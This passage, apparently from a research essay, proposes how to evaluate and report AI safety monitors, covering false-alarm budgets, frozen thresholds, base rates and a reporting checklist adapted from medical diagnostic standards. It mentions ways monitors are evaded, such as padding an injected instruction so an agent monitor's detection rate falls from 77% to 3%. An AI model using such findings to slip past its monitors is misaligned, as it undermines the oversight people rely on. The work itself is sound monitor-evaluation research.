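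The best evidence of inflation is that DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in a separate experiment, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spreads, DRIFT's TPR at an FPR of 5% would fall from about 80% to 11%.

The baseline is weaker evidence because it uses the reference answer, which a deployed monitor doesn't have, and a hallucination will usually differ from the reference even in a carefully written dataset. On the legal dataset, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.89 while both probes were close to 0.5, so a high baseline score doesn't mean a probe can use the same clue. A classifier that reads only the question and the answer being judged would be a fairer control, because it would have no more information than a deployed monitor.

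A probe that beats the baseline on one dataset can still be unreliable on others. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets, too low for any threshold to be much use.

Some of the paper's numbers also contradict each other. The baseline's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main table but about 0.50 in a diagram. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their main table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 is for a method that compares activations across ten sampled answers. If it is correct, RAGTruth is less difficult for these methods than they conclude. The HaluEval experiment is a good reason to test monitors on answers that models wrote themselves, but the paper's ranking of methods needs checking.

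### False alarms in warnings, abstentions and hand-offs

When errors are common, a monitor can raise more false alarms and still be useful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the example monitor checks them all:

| FPR | TPR | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 1 | 96% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 5% | 75% | 75 | 45 | 63% |
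| 10% | 85% | 85 | 90 | 49% |

If a person checks every answer that triggers an alarm, a team that can check 60 of every 1,000 answers could use the threshold with an FPR of 1%, which produces 59 alarms.

If the system abstains after an alarm, each false alarm withholds a correct answer from the user. Suppose each withheld correct answer counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrong answer that gets through counts as 3. Without a monitor, the total harm is 300. The best threshold for the example monitor has an FPR of about 5%, which reduces the total to about 119. At an FPR of 1% the total is 159, and at 0.1% it is about 234. An evaluation at an FPR of 0.1% would therefore suggest that the monitor prevents only 22% of the harm, when it could prevent 60%.

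A warning label leaves the answer visible, so each false alarm does less harm. At an FPR of 10%, 175 of the 1,000 answers would carry a warning, and about half of those warnings would be correct. That may be acceptable if the label is only a reminder to check a source. But people who often see wrong warnings may start to ignore them all, so a company should test the rate on users before adopting it.

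The limit also depends on whether the monitor marks single facts or whole answers. Jia and colleagues score each name or number and can use the highest score for the whole answer. A longer answer is then more likely to be wrongly flagged, just as a longer conversation is when each message is checked separately. A reader can tolerate a wrongly underlined date, but a system that withheld the whole answer for each such error would be very frustrating to use.

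On the medical benchmark, handing flagged answers to clinicians could give them a lot to read. If ReXTrust's scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, catching 80% of hallucinations would mean flagging about 11% of correct answers on MedGemma 4B and 37% on LLaVA 1.6, a general-purpose model. Because most of the answers were wrong, clinicians would have to read roughly two thirds of all answers for either model. Lawal and colleagues point out that a mistake about a polyp is more dangerous than misnaming a part of the gut. A hospital could therefore set the threshold to flag answers about polyps more readily than other answers.

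## What a report should contain

A chat service, a hospital and a company that runs agents will choose different thresholds, but they need the same facts about a monitor first. A report that includes these eleven items provides them:

1. The intended use and the false-alarm budget. An FPR of 1% may be far too high for blocking users and needlessly strict for a warning label, so readers have to know what an alarm triggers.
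2. Where the threshold came from and when the researchers froze it. Nobody can use test labels to set a threshold on live traffic.
3. The number and source of the harmless cases, separately for calibration and testing. The number limits how low an FPR the test can show, and the source determines whose traffic the result applies to.
4. The realised FPR with its 95% interval, per message, conversation or session. "1% FPR" may only be the target.
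5. The TPR at that threshold for each kind of problem case, with counts. An average can hide an attack that the monitor never catches.
6. Precision at two or three stated base rates. Precision on the test set mostly reflects how the researchers mixed the cases.
7. The FPR and TPR at the same threshold on a dataset that played no part in training or calibration. Without this, readers can't tell whether the threshold transfers.
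8. The data, budget and threshold rule for every baseline, which should match those for the new monitor. Otherwise the new monitor's lead may come entirely from its threshold.
9. Every choice the researchers made after looking at test results, including any cases they left out. Readers can only allow for the choices they know about.
10. AUROC, as a supplement. It helps readers distinguish a badly placed threshold from a monitor that can't rank the cases.
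11. The word "oracle" next to any result whose threshold depended on the test labels. In a table, it otherwise looks like any other result.

Some recent papers already report several of these well. In *MechAudit-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 40 attack methods, leaving the method under test out of the training data. The monitor caught 81.1% of attacks at an FPR of 0.70%, and more than half of the attacks for every method. When they left a whole category of methods out of training, the TPR was still 78.1%. Weng and colleagues report TPRs at exact FPRs separately from results at thresholds set on training data. They label these TPRs a "retrospective diagnostic" because they use the evaluation labels.

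### What existing guidance covers

Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for diagnostic tests since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items. Authors have to state the test's intended use, explain the sample size, give the full table of test results against true diagnoses, and report confidence intervals. They also have to define the cut-off for a positive result and say whether they set it in advance or found it by exploring the data.

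STARD includes the same details for any cut-off in the reference standard, the method that determines who really has the disease. For a hallucination monitor, the equivalent is the similarity score that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Another STARD item covers what other conditions the people without the disease had. A monitor's report should likewise describe its harmless cases.

The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* is a tool for reviewing studies of diagnostic accuracy. One of its questions is "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" Another is whether the researchers avoided a case-control design, in which they recruit known patients and healthy people separately. Many monitor benchmarks have an equivalent design, with attacks from one source and harmless prompts from another.

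The requirement to set a threshold in advance can be hard to meet. *Procalcitonin for the diagnosis of postoperative bacterial infection after adult cardiac surgery* reviewed eleven studies of a blood test and rated all of them at high risk of bias on that part of the assessment, because none had set a threshold in advance. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* suggest taking a pre-specified threshold from sources such as earlier studies, clinical guidelines or the manufacturer's recommendation. For a monitor, the developer's default threshold would count as pre-specified, as long as the developer had not tuned it on the same test set.

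QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now judge the risk of bias for each estimate instead of for the whole study. That would suit papers on monitors, which may use a frozen threshold in one table and an oracle threshold in another. For studies that compare tests, *QUADAS-C* (2021) adds questions such as whether each participant took all the tests or was assigned tests at random.

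None of this medical guidance calls for reporting a false-alarm budget or precision at other base rates. STARD recommends that authors discuss how far their findings generalise, but it does not call for testing the same cut-off on a second population.

Authors also may not follow a checklist. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which reports included only 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 version of STARD (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 articles in a radiology journal from 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained the intended sample size, fewer than 20% gave the table of test results against diagnoses, and only one article gave a registration number. Conferences and benchmark maintainers would probably get more complete reports by requiring a filled-in checklist than by recommending one.

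In computer security, Arp and colleagues make recommendations similar to many of the eleven items. They recommend separate validation data for thresholds, simple baselines, and ROC curves that stop at the highest FPR a deployment could tolerate. They also want authors to discuss the workload that false alarms would create, and advise against removing test cases with uncertain labels. But their list mainly describes mistakes to avoid, so an author can follow it without documenting how. Several of the 30 papers they reviewed didn't describe tuning well enough to show whether it had used test data. Of the 49 authors who answered their survey, 62% thought this mistake was easy to avoid.

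Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for monitors that read records of AI agents' actions. Researchers should fix thresholds without test data, report precision at stated attack rates, and give the FPR for each kind of harmless case and the TPR for each kind of attack. They should apply the same protocol to monitors released by others, including those monitors' own decision rules. Three recommendations go beyond the eleven items here:

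- Report what share of the tool calls in the test involve tools that the monitor saw in training.
- Include a simple baseline that reads only the text, and change any cue that an attacker controls to see whether the monitor depends on it.
- When a monitor fails on a new benchmark, train the same kind of monitor within that benchmark to check that the task is learnable.

Results on padded injections are worth adding for agent monitors. Abbasi and colleagues found that padding the text of an injected instruction with 1,200 characters cut one monitor's true positive rate from 77% to 3%.

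Their paper is also a good example of how to disclose choices. They state that they wrote some of their analysis plans after seeing related results. They registered predictions about the released monitor before running it and reported that one, about its precision, failed.

Tehabsim and colleagues focus on jailbreak monitors. They recommend reporting where the calibration data came from, the realised FPR on deployment-like traffic, and the TPR for each attack family at a stated budget, with AUROC as a complement. If a monitor compares prompts with a reference set, they also recommend reporting results for several random draws of that set. They don't cover base rates or the treatment of baselines.

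Most of the eleven items therefore come from earlier guidance. The main additions are a budget that follows from the intended use, the same threshold rule for every baseline, a list of all choices that depended on test results, and a fixed label for oracle results.

### Proposed operating points

Researchers without a particular deployment in mind still need a false-alarm budget. The budgets proposed below are based on the examples in earlier sections, because nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms users and reviewers will accept in each case.

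| Use | Proposed highest FPR | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | 0.1% | Conversation |
| Human review | 1%, or less if reviewers can't read that many | Conversation |
| Offline audit | 5% | Session |
| User-facing warning | 5% | Answer |

For blocking, a 0.1% limit falls between the refusal rates of Anthropic's newer monitors on production traffic and the increase in refusals that helped restrict the use of its older ones. A second limit should apply to groups of legitimate users, perhaps 1% for questions from chemists or security researchers.

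The highest FPR that human reviewers can handle depends heavily on volume. At an FPR of 1%, a company with 20,000 conversations a day would have about 200 false alarms, which a few people could read, but a company with a million would need a much lower FPR. An audit can sample sessions if there are too many to check.

The 5% limit on the false positive rate for warnings is meant for cases where errors are common, as in the earlier example where a tenth of the answers were wrong. If only one answer in a thousand is wrong, a 5% false positive rate would make nearly all the warnings false, so the limit should be closer to the one for human review.

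### A sample report

Here is a completed report for the example monitor, with invented data. The team intends it for human review of a chat service's conversations.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Human review of 20,000 conversations a day. Reviewers can read 210. |
| False-alarm budget | 1% of harmless conversations |
| Threshold | 2.39, frozen on 2 March, before any test |
| Threshold rule | Lowest threshold that keeps the true FPR at or below 1% with 95% confidence |
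| Calibration cases | 10,000 harmless conversations from February, one per user. A reviewer checked the highest-scoring 150 and removed five harmful ones. |
| Harmless test cases | 20,000 conversations from 9 to 15 March, from other users. A reviewer checked every alarm. |
| Realised FPR | 0.83% (166 of 20,000; interval 0.71% to 0.97%) |
| TPR, all problem cases | 47.5% (190 of 400; 43% to 52%) |
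| TPR, direct requests | 65% (104 of 160; 57% to 72%) |
| TPR, jailbreaks | 44% (70 of 160; 36% to 52%) |
| TPR, requests not in English | 20% (16 of 80; 13% to 30%) |
| Precision by base rate | 37% at 1%, 5.4% at 0.1%, 0.6% at 0.01% |
| Second dataset, same threshold | FPR 2.9% (88 of 3,000; 2.4% to 3.6%), TPR 67% (101 of 150; 59% to 74%) |
| Baseline | An existing guard model with the same calibration cases, budget and rule. FPR 0.87%, TPR 40.5%. |
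| Difference in TPR | 7.0 points in favour of the new monitor (paired interval 2.5 to 11.5) |
| Choices made after seeing test results | The team decided to report requests not in English separately. |
| AUROC | 0.95 (0.94 to 0.96) |
| Oracle result | TPR of 50% at an FPR of exactly 1% on the test data |

The monitor stays within its budget on the service's own traffic but exceeds it on the second dataset, where its scores run higher. Another company would have to recalibrate it before use. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read about 17 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor would miss about half of the harmful ones. It also misses four in five requests that aren't in English, but the team noticed this only after the test and should check the result on new cases.

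### Reading a paper that leaves items out

Readers can often recover part of the missing information. If a paper gives precision, TPR and the share p of problem cases in the test set, then

FPR = TPR × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision].

Suppose a paper reports a precision of 95% and a TPR of 90% on a test set with equal numbers of problem and harmless cases. The FPR is then 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 4.7%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision would be only 1.9%.

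Accuracy and F1 on a balanced test set also determine the operating point, because

TPR = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1).

An accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.89 give a TPR of 81% and an FPR of about 1%. But the F1 is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.885 to 0.895, which allows any FPR from zero to 5%. Readers should redo such calculations at both ends of the rounding range before relying on them.

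AUROC alone gives much less. To the left of a given FPR, the ROC curve is never higher than the TPR at that FPR, and to the right it is never higher than 1. The AUROC is therefore at most FPR × TPR + (1 − FPR), which means that

TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / FPR.

At an FPR of 1%, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90%. An AUROC of 0.99 or less guarantees nothing.

| What the paper provides | What a reader can work out | What stays unknown |
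|---|---|---|
| TPR, precision and the mix of cases | FPR, and precision at any base rate | Whether the threshold depended on test labels |
| ROC curve | AUROC, and the TPR at any FPR that the plot shows clearly | The threshold and its FPR on new data |
| AUROC alone | A lower limit on the TPR, usually zero at low FPRs | The operating point |
| Score, label and source of every case | Every metric with its interval, and whether a threshold set on one source transfers to another | Whether the authors chose layers, prompts or seeds on these cases |

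A TPR read from an ROC curve is always an oracle result, and at low FPRs the reading may also be imprecise. The monitor's published scores for each example are far more useful, although they can't show whether the labels are right or how the monitor would score a company's own traffic.

A reader who is deciding whether to use a monitor can go through a paper as follows:

1. Decide on a false-alarm budget and a likely range of base rates before looking at the results.
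2. Find or calculate the TPR and FPR at one threshold. If the paper gives only AUROC, stop here and ask the authors for the scores.
3. Put an interval around the FPR. For example, 4 false alarms in 400 harmless cases is a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%.
4. Calculate precision at each base rate.
5. Look for the data that set the threshold. If the paper doesn't name any, treat the result as an oracle result.
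6. Check how the baselines got their thresholds, and ignore small leads if the paper doesn't explain this.
7. Score a few thousand of your own harmless cases. No calculation from the paper can replace this step.

### Objections

Companies that want to keep their traffic private can still publish the number of conversations, the dates, the sampling method and the realised FPR without releasing any text, as Anthropic did with its flag rates. Outsiders can't check these figures, but the figures are still more informative than a benchmark score.

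Researchers without access to private traffic can use public collections of real conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set its thresholds on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, so that each monitor flagged 1% of them. On LMSYS, another public collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Flagging only 1% there required thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. A company could reasonably expect its own traffic to differ by at least as much. Still, Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between two collections of real users' prompts than from curated instructions to either one.

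The WildChat sample contained no messages over 512 tokens and no conversations flagged as toxic, so it can't be used to estimate how often a monitor would flag long documents or harmless but crude messages.

Anyone can download thousands of harmless prompts, so even a small laboratory has little excuse for having too few to calibrate a monitor that reads ordinary prompts. Records of agents or verified honest answers can be expensive, but researchers with few cases can still report what their data support. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) had only 51 safe cases for calibration. Even a threshold at the highest of 51 scores has an average true FPR of 1/52, or 1.9%, so the paper couldn't reliably set a threshold for 1%. It reports the target and realised FPRs together and explains that they may differ for this reason.

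Researchers can also state that they haven't calibrated a threshold at all. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does this, and gives a formula for anyone who wants to set one later. If a share q of m safe calibration cases scores above the threshold, then with probability 1 − δ the true FPR is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, so if 1% of the cases exceed a threshold, the formula guarantees only that the threshold's FPR is below 5.3%. The formula is loose partly because it holds for every threshold at once. For a single budget, the Neyman-Pearson rule described earlier needs far fewer cases.

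The standard doesn't require a single FPR for every use, since the budget depends on the intended use, but papers are hard to compare if each picks a different rate. Researchers can solve this by also reporting the TPR at a few common budgets, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, if they have enough harmless cases. Tehabsim and colleagues report 1% as the stricter rate for deployment and 5% for comparison with earlier work. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* repeats its main analysis at six rates from 0.1% to 10%, which shows that its conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of 1%.

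Developers can also rescale a monitor's scores, as Berlin does, so that each score always corresponds to the same FPR: 10% for a score of 0.1, 1% for 0.3 and 0.1% for 0.5. Customers can then choose a threshold for their own use and keep it when the developer releases a new version, provided their harmless traffic resembles the calibration data.

The most serious objection is that a paper could include all eleven items and still be misleading, because researchers can get a low FPR by testing on easy harmless cases. Arp and colleagues show how easily this happens with a detector of malicious Android apps. The detector caught 96.4% of the malicious apps when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when both kinds came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was one of the detector's five strongest signs that an app was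 harmless.

Reporting the false positive rate (FPR) separately for each kind of harmless case makes it harder to hide that a test was too easy. A jailbreak monitor's report could have one row for ordinary conversations, one for harmless questions on dangerous subjects, and one for fiction and role-play. Researchers should average these rows only if they know how common each kind is in the intended use. They should also publish a random sample of the harmless cases, because a reader who looks through 50 of them can often tell whether the test was too easy.
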